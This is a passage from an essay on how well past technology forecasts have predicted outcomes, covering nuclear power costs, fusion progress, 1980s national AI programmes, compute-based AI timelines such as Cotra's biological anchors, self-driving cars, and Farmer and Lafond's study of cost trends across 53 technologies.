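In his 2019 book on AI, Stuart Russell uses the story of Rutherford and Szilard to argue that breakthroughs come without warning, so it isn't safe to assume that general AI is impossible or very far off. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake", as quoted in *Human Compatible*, The Human Journey's summary of the book.

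The obvious objection to drawing lessons from Rutherford's mistake is selection bias. A single reversal shows that a surprise is possible but not how likely it is, and leading scientists have sometimes been right to call something hopeless. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the claim, other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the physicists' verdict has stood. People seldom cite this case as evidence that experts can be trusted, though it is just as relevant as Rutherford's.

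Russell can accept the objection, because he is mainly arguing for precaution. If being unprepared would be catastrophic, a 10% chance is enough reason to prepare, which was Rabi's point. The objection is much stronger against citing Szilard as evidence that AGI will probably arrive soon.

Progress was also less sudden than the story suggests. Szilard had his idea within a day of Rutherford's speech, but he needed a reaction that nobody discovered for another five years, and the first pile came four years after that. Szilard was right about the path, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that when he warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years.

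Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, takes the same position on AI. He sees no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI but thinks it needs conceptual breakthroughs, which are "inherently unpredictable". He quotes the estimate of "five to 500 years" that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave in 1977, and says it still holds. Russell also guessed that within a decade researchers would move back from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. So far they have mostly trained ever larger neural networks instead.

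### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that his listeners' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were about a hundred. Uranium is cheap for the energy it contains, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant and paying interest on the loans.

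France had nearly ideal conditions for cutting those costs. One state-owned utility ordered 58 reactors in a few standard designs, mostly from one manufacturer, and faced little political opposition. Yet Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last. He called this "negative learning". Grubler had to infer costs from the utility's yearly spending. Figures for individual plants, published by France's audit court in 2012, showed a smaller increase, at most about a doubling. But costs still rose, contrary to the usual expectation that they fall with experience.

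*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell steeply at first, then rose sharply for plants still under construction when the Three Mile Island reactor melted down in 1979. In South Korea, costs fell by about half from the first plant to the latest. The Koreans had bought several foreign designs, settled on one, and built it repeatedly, often in pairs on the same site.

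Lovering and her colleagues measured "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, and Grubler and two co-authors criticised that choice. Interest matters a lot when a project runs late, because at 7% a year it adds about 19% to a bill spread evenly over five years and about 73% to one spread over fifteen. The Korean figures also come from the industry, and in 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Still, costs rose so much less in South Korea than in the United States that nuclear physics can't be the main reason for the American increases.

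Large plants built on site give engineers few chances to learn. If a country starts one reactor a year and each takes seven years to build, it will have begun six more before the first one runs. France's 58 reactors also amount to fewer than six doublings of cumulative production, whereas a factory that makes small, identical units can reach six in a few years.

The small number of units cannot be the whole explanation, though. At a learning rate of 20%, six doublings would have cut French costs by almost three-quarters. But French engineers kept changing the reactors, raising their output from 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then 1,450, and substantially redesigning the last four. In the United States, regulators often changed the rules during construction, and crews had to redo finished work. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that about 70% of the American cost increase between 1976 and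 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Crews also lose their skills when orders stop. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

The path claim was true of nuclear power, which supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. Strauss was wrong about the price.

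### The triple product

Fission works at room temperature because neutrons can drift into a nucleus. Fusion joins two nuclei that repel each other, usually deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. They must collide so fast that the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A hydrogen bomb reaches this temperature by setting off a fission bomb first. A power station has to heat the fuel more gently and keep the heat in with magnetic fields, or squeeze a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

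In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would require. Physicists now commonly combine his conditions into the triple product:

triple product = *n* × *T* × *τ*<sub>E</sub>

Here *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and *T* is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million degrees. The energy confinement time, *τ*<sub>E</sub>, is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. The plasma itself can last much longer. In 2025 the French machine WEST kept a plasma going for 22 minutes, but its energy confinement time was a fraction of a second. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is supposed to reach 10<sup>20</sup> nuclei per cubic metre, 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, for a triple product of 7.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

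Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compile the measured values for tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machines that have come closest. These are some of the records:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Time per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 10 months |
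| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.0 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 9 years |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 14 years |

The record rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years on average, faster than Moore's law. But most of the gain came in the first decade. Extending the 1969 to 1978 trend would have put ITER's planned value at about 1985. No tokamak had beaten TFTR's 1995 record by the time Wurzel and Hsu published.

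*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives cost as the usual explanation for the slowdown. T-3 fitted in a room, but larger plasmas hold their heat longer, so researchers needed ever bigger machines, and ITER will cost more than $25 billion.

The triple product is also an imperfect measure of how close a machine is to producing power. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but a higher temperature can't make up for a lack of either. TFTR set its record partly by running exceptionally hot, at 43 keV, and produced 16% as much fusion power as it took in for heating. In 1997 JET, the European tokamak in England, produced 63% as much with a triple product about 40% lower.

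### The 1976 plan

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a fusion plan in which the date for a demonstration power plant depended on funding. With as much money as researchers could usefully spend, the date was 1990. At three lower levels of funding, the dates were 1993, 1998 and 2005. If the budget stayed the same, the plant might never be built.

A 1980 US law set the goal of running a demonstration fusion plant by the end of the century, but Congress never provided the money. The magnetic fusion budget fell from about $470 million in 1984 to about $230 million in 1997, before allowing for inflation. In 1986 the government finished MFTF-B, a $372 million machine in California that would have tested an alternative to the tokamak, and shut it down without running any experiments.

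Supporters of fusion therefore say that the planners' forecast never failed, because nobody funded any of the schedules that ended in a power plant. That's a fair defence of the planners, but it doesn't show that the money would have been enough. In the early 1980s researchers learned that tokamaks held heat less well the more they were heated, and then a German team found a way of running the machine that roughly doubled the confinement time. Nobody had planned on either discovery. ITER has had far more money than any earlier fusion machine and has still been delayed. In 2006 its members hoped to start it up in 2016, and it is now due to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039.

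### Past breakeven

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California takes the other approach, firing 192 laser beams to compress a pellet of fuel. It opened in 2009, and its scientists aimed to reach ignition by 2012, a target based largely on computer simulations. In 2013 its best shots produced about 1% as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered. The ratio was only 9% in February 2021, but reached 69% that August, 151% in December 2022 and 413% in April 2025.

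Gain rose so suddenly because the fuel had begun to heat itself. Small improvements add little gain until the fuel passes a threshold, beyond which each reaction helps set off more. Yet the triple product of the best shots fell, because fuel that burns well also flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the triple product for NIF once the fuel ignites.

NIF is still far from being a power station. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and the best shot released 8.6. Modern lasers would waste less, but a power station would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF fires about once a day. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a gain of about 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets.

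Breakeven is not enough for a power plant. Suppose a magnetic plant puts 50 megawatts of heat into the plasma using equipment that is 40% efficient, so it needs 125 megawatts of electricity. At breakeven, a gain of 1, the plasma gives out 100 megawatts of heat in all, which turbines that are also 40% efficient turn into 40 megawatts of electricity. At a gain of 20, they produce 420 megawatts. The plant must also breed its own tritium, and its walls must withstand fast neutrons for years. No experiment has yet tested either at full scale.

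In late 2026 nobody is selling electricity from fusion. JET closed in 2023 after setting a record of 69 megajoules in one run, with a gain of 0.37. A private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building SPARC, a tokamak that is much smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets, and aims for a gain above 1. In 2025 Wurzel and Hsu listed SPARC for 2027 and noted that both its schedule and ITER's had slipped since their earlier survey.

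Some investors in AI are already counting on fusion. Eschaton's *All We Need Is More Magic* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg report in which Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, calls fusion the most realistic answer to data centres' growing need for power in the "not-so-distant future". He expects data centres to need 3 terawatts in 2040, not far below the world's average electricity use today. ITER is not due to burn deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039.

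### Twenty years away

In October 2026 Quiggin gave his reprinted review of Kurzweil the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away." The joke about fusion has a factual basis, since the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva that people would learn to control fusion within two decades.

The comparison with fusion is a good argument against claims to know when advanced AI will arrive. Fusion researchers had a physical theory, a numerical target and an exponential trend, and they still could not predict when they would reach the target. AI researchers have less to base a forecast on. *What happens when superintelligence doesn't appear in a few months*, an article in Tech Policy Press, observes that for fusion, unlike superintelligence, people at least know what they would measure.

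Researchers understand AI less well than fusion, but that doesn't mean AI will take even longer. Fusion is hard to achieve even though researchers know exactly what a reactor must do, because it needs extreme temperatures and huge equipment. AI has no known requirement of that kind.

Fusion is also a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve, because a fusion plant with a gain of 0.9 produces nothing it can sell. Researchers had to fund every machine from public budgets or from investors willing to wait decades. AI companies already have paying customers, and they learn from millions of users within days, while a fusion team may wait twenty years for a larger machine. Sales would do less to fund AI development if demand proved as limited as Quiggin suspects.

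### The six questions

| Question | Bomb | Power reactors | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there physical reason to think it possible? | Only after 1938 | Yes, from the first pile | Yes, from the Sun and later the hydrogen bomb |
| Could people measure progress? | Yes, by *k* | Yes, by cost per kilowatt | Yes, by triple product and gain |
| Were tests quick and cheap? | Small piles took weeks | A plant took five years or more | Shots were quick, new machines very slow |
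| Did money keep coming? | Yes, because of the war | Orders collapsed in the United States but continued in Asia | It shrank after the mid-1980s |
| Did each step pay for itself? | No | Sometimes | No |
| Were there other routes? | Several | A few reactor types | Many, but most got little money |

Neither the bomb nor fusion brought in revenue during development, and researchers had a good way to measure progress on both. But the bomb's builders needed only a few working devices, at almost any price, and a frightened government funded several approaches at once. A fusion plant has to run for decades and compete with gas turbines and solar panels.

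Private companies have resumed work on some of the neglected approaches to fusion. Most have chosen designs with lower triple products than the best tokamaks because they expect the finished plants to be cheaper. Wurzel and Hsu note that some of these designs now outperform the early tokamaks that started the rapid progress of the 1970s.

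## Earlier attempts to schedule machine intelligence

Governments and researchers have been setting dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Two large programmes in the 1980s tried to build it according to a plan. Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power and predicted when machines would match it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. One target was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

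The project's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, committed it to logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Machines with many processors, built from new chips, would make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. The planners hoped that at that speed programs could search enough stored knowledge to understand ordinary language.

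The engineers built most of the hardware. By 1992 their largest machine linked 512 processors and ran at roughly the lower end of the planned speed range. The New York Times reported that year that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering to give the software away. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that few people needed a special machine for logic. Faster hardware also did little to improve translation, because nobody knew how to write down everything a translator knows as rules.

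Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, credit the project with strengthening Japan's computer industry, but say that America's lead in AI grew over the same decade. Good translation software arrived later. Around 1990, IBM researchers began to learn translation statistically from documents available in two languages, and Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. The Japanese planners were right that computers would translate, but they chose the wrong method and expected success about 25 years too early.

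### Strategic Computing

The Japanese announcement alarmed the US Congress, and this alarm helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money for its own programme. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It described a military radar that lost track of four approaching aircraft when they suddenly split up. Programmers took several days to correct the software, and DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot.

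The plan arranged the work as a pyramid. Shared chip-making services and research computers would help engineers design better chips, the chips would go into parallel computers, and the computers would run programs for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. At the top were robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. These three products were chosen to appeal to the military services, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

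The programme's founders disagreed about whether anyone could promise such products. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to build up the technology and see what became possible. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says he thought naming applications in advance was "something of a fool's errand". He was in effect making the path claim. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the date claim, and he insisted on applications and timelines because Congress would not pay without them.

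Roland and Shiman, historians whom DARPA hired and then stopped paying before they had finished, report these results:

| Part of the plan | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| Chip-making service for researchers | Worked well |
| Parallel computers | Worked, but were very hard to program |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Vision | No method that worked consistently |
| Expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) | Useful for particular jobs, but no general-purpose system |
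| Battle management | Two planning systems in use by the Navy |
| Pilot's associate | Cancelled, with some useful components |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled |

The land vehicle needed expert systems and vision, which had looked like the most promising technologies in 1983. On its first public run in 1985, it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace and had trouble with shadows.

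A plan like this is fragile because each layer depends on the ones below. If five layers each have an 80% chance of meeting their targets on time, all five will do so only about a third of the time. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail, a rate that is acceptable when projects are independent but would ruin a plan in which each project depends on earlier ones.

They end by contrasting the programme with Apollo. They argue that managers can coordinate a huge number of components if all of them are "in hand or within reach". But DARPA needed components that nobody had invented, and "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance".

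Apollo had unsolved problems too. Nobody had a stable F-1 engine in 1961, but Rocketdyne's engineers had numerical targets to test each design against. Nobody could set similar targets for a general-purpose expert system. Researchers had programs that could chain rules together and others that could reason with uncertainty, but they did not know what else general reasoning required.

Strategic Computing also had much less money than Apollo. It spent about $1 billion, roughly a twenty-fifth of Apollo's cost before adjusting for inflation. Budget cuts disrupted it in 1986 and 1987, and its managers tried at least eight ways of running it. Steadier funding might have saved some projects, but the hardware's history suggests that money was not the main problem. According to Roland and Shiman, the planners wanted machines that ran 10 billion instructions a second. In late 1996, an Intel supercomputer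 descended from a design the programme had funded passed a trillion calculations a second, but nobody had yet developed machine intelligence to run on it.

The approach that eventually worked already existed. Roland and Shiman mention that "the new connectionism", which modelled computers on the brain's network of neurons, influenced the programme in the late 1980s and then faded. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University described a small neural network that had learned to steer a van. Vision, speech and language systems now use far larger networks, trained on far more data. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that it was too early for many of the programme's goals. That seems right, since today's networks need computing power that nobody could buy in 1989.

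### Forecasts from computing power

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10<sup>9</sup> bits of memory would play his imitation game well. He expected an average questioner to mistake it for a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. Turing was right about the memory, since a good home computer had about that much (125 megabytes) in 2000. But no program played the game convincingly until the 2020s. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests.

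The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, or 10<sup>9</sup> a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this work, so Moravec multiplied by 75,000 and rounded up to 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He thought the software would keep up, because AI programs had always improved as researchers got faster computers.

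Moravec's hardware forecast was very accurate. Nvidia's GeForce 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, does roughly 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. However, he estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, which would take a machine of the speed Moravec forecast about a hundred years. AI improved in the 2020s because companies filled data centres with chips like Nvidia's, which his argument did not account for.

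Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet on it, under much stricter rules than Turing's, including two-hour interviews. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He expected the software to take most of another decade and thought researchers would develop it by scanning the brain and copying how its regions work.

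In 2025, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second at ordinary precision, 1/200 of what Kurzweil had forecast for 2020. At the lower precision that AI systems can use, the gap is around tenfold. He was further off about the software. Developers trained language models to predict text, and hardly any of their method came from brain scans. His forecast that a computer would pass the test by 2029 looks much more plausible than it did in 2005, but even if it comes true, he will have been wrong about the method.

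### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accounted for training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated computation as a key bottleneck, which let her forecast from something measurable. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

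Her model compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation somebody could afford. The requirement falls as researchers improve their algorithms, and the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

Nobody knew how much computation machine intelligence would require, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. At the low end, a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for thirty years, about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, does 10<sup>24</sup> in all. At the high end, the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history did perhaps 10<sup>41</sup>. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as large as a brain. These depended on how long the network had to work on a task before getting feedback on whether it had succeeded.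 The weighted result was around a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3. Her median date was about 2050, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance by 2031.

Two years later, Cotra raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She now thought an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly help build the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rate of improvement she assumed, chips would take about eight years to improve that much.

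In early 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI measured about 200%. "Effective computation", which combines better algorithms with more computing, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

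A simplified calculation shows how much each error mattered. It keeps growth constant, whereas Cotra let it slow down, which is partly why her own dates were later:

| Annual growth used | Effective computation grows by | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only computing corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
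| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could yet test improvements on it directly. Alexander says later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible improvements.

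John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson had extended to include AI speeding up AI research. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method because 2030 fits what people in the field now expect. That is weak confirmation, since the event hasn't happened and they could all be wrong. Cotra's original date hasn't passed either, and her definition is demanding.

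*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was unsound. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate, and the essay takes this as a sign that the calculation has little to do with how intelligence arose. Averaging such estimates helps only if at least some of them are based on the right idea. Alexander replies that the extreme estimates cancel out and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date, which supports Cotra's answer more than her method.

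They also disagree about whether AI has changed course since 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The essay says this happened when developers let models do more computing while answering a question, which improved them without a much bigger training run. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter on the essay objects that such answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so the gain is limited. Alexander sees the change, which Cotra's model did not include, as a kink in the trend but not a new paradigm.

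One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure determined the answer in advance and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number to keep a respectable date. Alexander doubts it, because Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The reader points out that her 2022 update changed several other assumptions, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020. Nobody can test this suspicion, but it applies to any forecast with many adjustable inputs.

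### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed. One failed prediction came from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

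Cotra's median was thirty years away. Yudkowsky noticed that Charles Platt, the writer who had challenged Vinge, had said AI forecasters always choose thirty years. In an imagined exchange in *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's retelling of the dispute, Yudkowsky says that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

The clustering suggests that many forecasters pick a number of years that feels comfortable. But Cotra published her inputs, so other people could find the faulty one and replace it, which nobody can do with Simon's forecast of twenty years.

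### Driverless cars

Carnegie Mellon's researchers kept working on self-driving vehicles after DARPA cancelled its own project. In 1995 one of their cars steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States. The researchers worked the pedals, so the 98% covered only steering and could have made full self-driving seem closer than it was.

Twenty years later, companies began promising dates for self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said he wanted the technology ready before his elder son was old enough for a driving licence, which was four and a half years away. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Ford gave up its project in 2022, and Musk's million robotaxis did not appear.

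Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It has kept expanding to new cities, but its cars still operate only in areas that Waymo has prepared. Urmson was nearly right about the first service but much too early in predicting that driverless cars would replace the driving licence.

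Rare situations caused much of the delay. American traffic kills about one person per 80 million miles. To be 95% sure that its cars do at least as well, a driverless-car company would need about 240 million miles without a death, by the same reasoning that required 300 successful firings of a rocket engine. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 48 years to cover that distance. Apollo's engineers avoided this problem by setting off bombs to cause the fault they feared. Driverless-car companies likewise stage dangerous situations on test tracks and in simulation, but somebody has to think of each situation first. In San Francisco in 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits,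 and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

An AI that succeeds 98% of the time may be useful or useless, depending on how serious a mistake would be. That success rate may be high enough for writing code, since a programmer can throw away bad code, but too low for driving a car, since a crash can't be undone.

### The six questions

The brain was good evidence that machine intelligence was possible, but people learned little from it about how to build such a machine. Progress was easiest to see in speech recognition, where laboratories funded by DARPA ran their programs on the same recordings and counted the wrong words. Nobody had a comparable score for general reasoning. Researchers could test software quickly, but testing the land vehicle took longer because it had to go out on a road.

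Governments paid for most of the work in the 1980s and cut their spending when the results were disappointing. Some expert systems earned money, but the Fifth Generation project's machines found few buyers. Both efforts focused mostly on rules and logic. Neural networks were the main alternative, and researchers continued to work on them with much smaller budgets.

The path claim fits this history best. Computers now translate, recognise speech and drive taxis, mostly by methods the 1980s planners had not chosen. These examples are all successes, though, and nobody has yet built the general intelligence that both programmes were working towards.

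Computing power kept growing much as Moravec expected, but its growth was a poor guide to what AI could do until researchers found methods that improved reliably with more computation. After that, Cotra's extrapolation turned out to be too slow. The predicted dates have been the least accurate. Most were far too early, though Cotra's is probably too late.

Forecasters predicted the hardware correctly and for good reasons, but they were less successful at explaining how it would produce intelligence. Cotra came closest because she expected larger training runs to keep working, but even she didn't predict how fast the algorithms would improve.

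## How well past trends have predicted technologies in general

People chose chips, rockets, aircraft and reactors as examples in the debate about AI, so these technologies may not be typical. To find out how technologies usually behave, researchers have collected data on dozens at once, including many that people would be unlikely to choose as examples, such as polystyrene and electric cookers. They then made forecasts using only the data available up to a past date and compared them with what happened next.

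### Forecasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the yearly costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that cost follows a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + *μ* + a random shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and it is negative when a technology gets cheaper. On a log scale, a constant drift means the same percentage change every year, so the model is Moore's law with random shocks added. The effects of these shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the model predicts that later improvements will start from the higher price. A line fitted through the whole history would instead predict that the price will fall back to the line.

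Farmer and Lafond made each forecast by taking the latest cost and extending the average rate of change over the previous *m* years, mostly using *m* = 5. They did this from every possible starting year, for up to twenty years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

If the model is right, the variance of the forecast error is:

*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and *t* is the number of years ahead. The *t* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, an error the forecast repeats every year. With five years of data (*m* = 5), the bracket is 5 + 5 = 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 + 80 = 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows from about 3.2*K* to 10*K*. With sixteen years of data, the bracket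 at twenty years falls from 100 to 45.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows *K*. Farmer and Lafond had to estimate it from the same five yearly changes, which doubles the figures to 20 and 200. The real squared errors were about twice that, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this and chose its value to fit the errors. The adjusted model matched the growth of the errors over all twenty years.

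Anyone making a date claim needs to know how many years these errors amount to. For solar panels, *K* is 0.15 and costs fell by about 10% a year. The typical error after twenty years is therefore 1.5 on the log scale, which means a price 4.5 times too high or too low. At solar's usual pace, that is about fifteen years of progress. The same calculation for some of the other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates and five years of data, gives:

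| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Typical error of a 20-year forecast, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 |
| Transistors | −39% | 5 |
| Memory chips | −36% | 8 |
| Solar panels | −10% | 15 |
| PVC plastic | −7% | 9 |

Allowing for runs of good and bad years would make each error almost a third larger. The errors differ much less than the rates of improvement because shocks tend to be larger in technologies that improve faster. A rapid trend therefore lets a forecaster predict large changes, but it doesn't necessarily make the predicted dates more precise.

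These results support the trend claim fairly well. Farmer and Lafond found that costs sometimes departed from their trends, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts based on longer histories were also more accurate, up to the sixteen years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly, which suggests that most technologies improve at a fairly stable rate.

### How they chose the technologies

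Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because published data were available. They dropped 13, about a fifth, whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 14% a year over the twenty years of data.

Dropping them matters less for the forecasts than it might seem, because the method doesn't assume that costs fall. Given five years of rising nuclear costs, it would have predicted further rises. But a technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would also be dropped for showing no significant improvement overall, and the method forecasts such reversals badly. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The sample is also not evidence that technologies generally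 get cheaper, because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that did.

The 53 that remain are an odd collection. Thirty-nine are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. The price of oil, the raw material for most plastics, began to quadruple the next year. As a result, many of the forecasts were never tested against the biggest shock those industries had faced in decades. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but this would not reveal a problem that most of the data share.

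There is also less evidence about long forecasts. Only nine of the 53 technologies have the 26 years of data needed to test a twenty-year forecast made from five yearly changes. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress seems to have been slightly slower than predicted.

### Time or production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on a similar collection of 62 technologies. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, forecast best, and Moore's law, which relates cost to time, did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reached much the same conclusion with 51 products, although it gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

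The near tie is unsurprising because production usually grows so steadily that the two laws predict much the same costs. A better test would be a few years in which production grew by 40%, followed by a few in which it didn't grow at all.

The number of rockets launched each year stopped growing after the 1960s. A forecaster who assumed that launch costs would keep falling each year at their 1960s rate would have expected far cheaper launches by 2000 than were available. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, fits launch costs well, especially since 2000. Each 1% increase in cumulative payload went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, or about 21% for each doubling.

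This doesn't prove that launching more rockets makes them cheaper, because cheaper rockets also attract more customers. Lafond and his co-authors mention the same problem, and they cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Still, it is risky to assume that a trend would continue if production stopped growing.

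### Solar power

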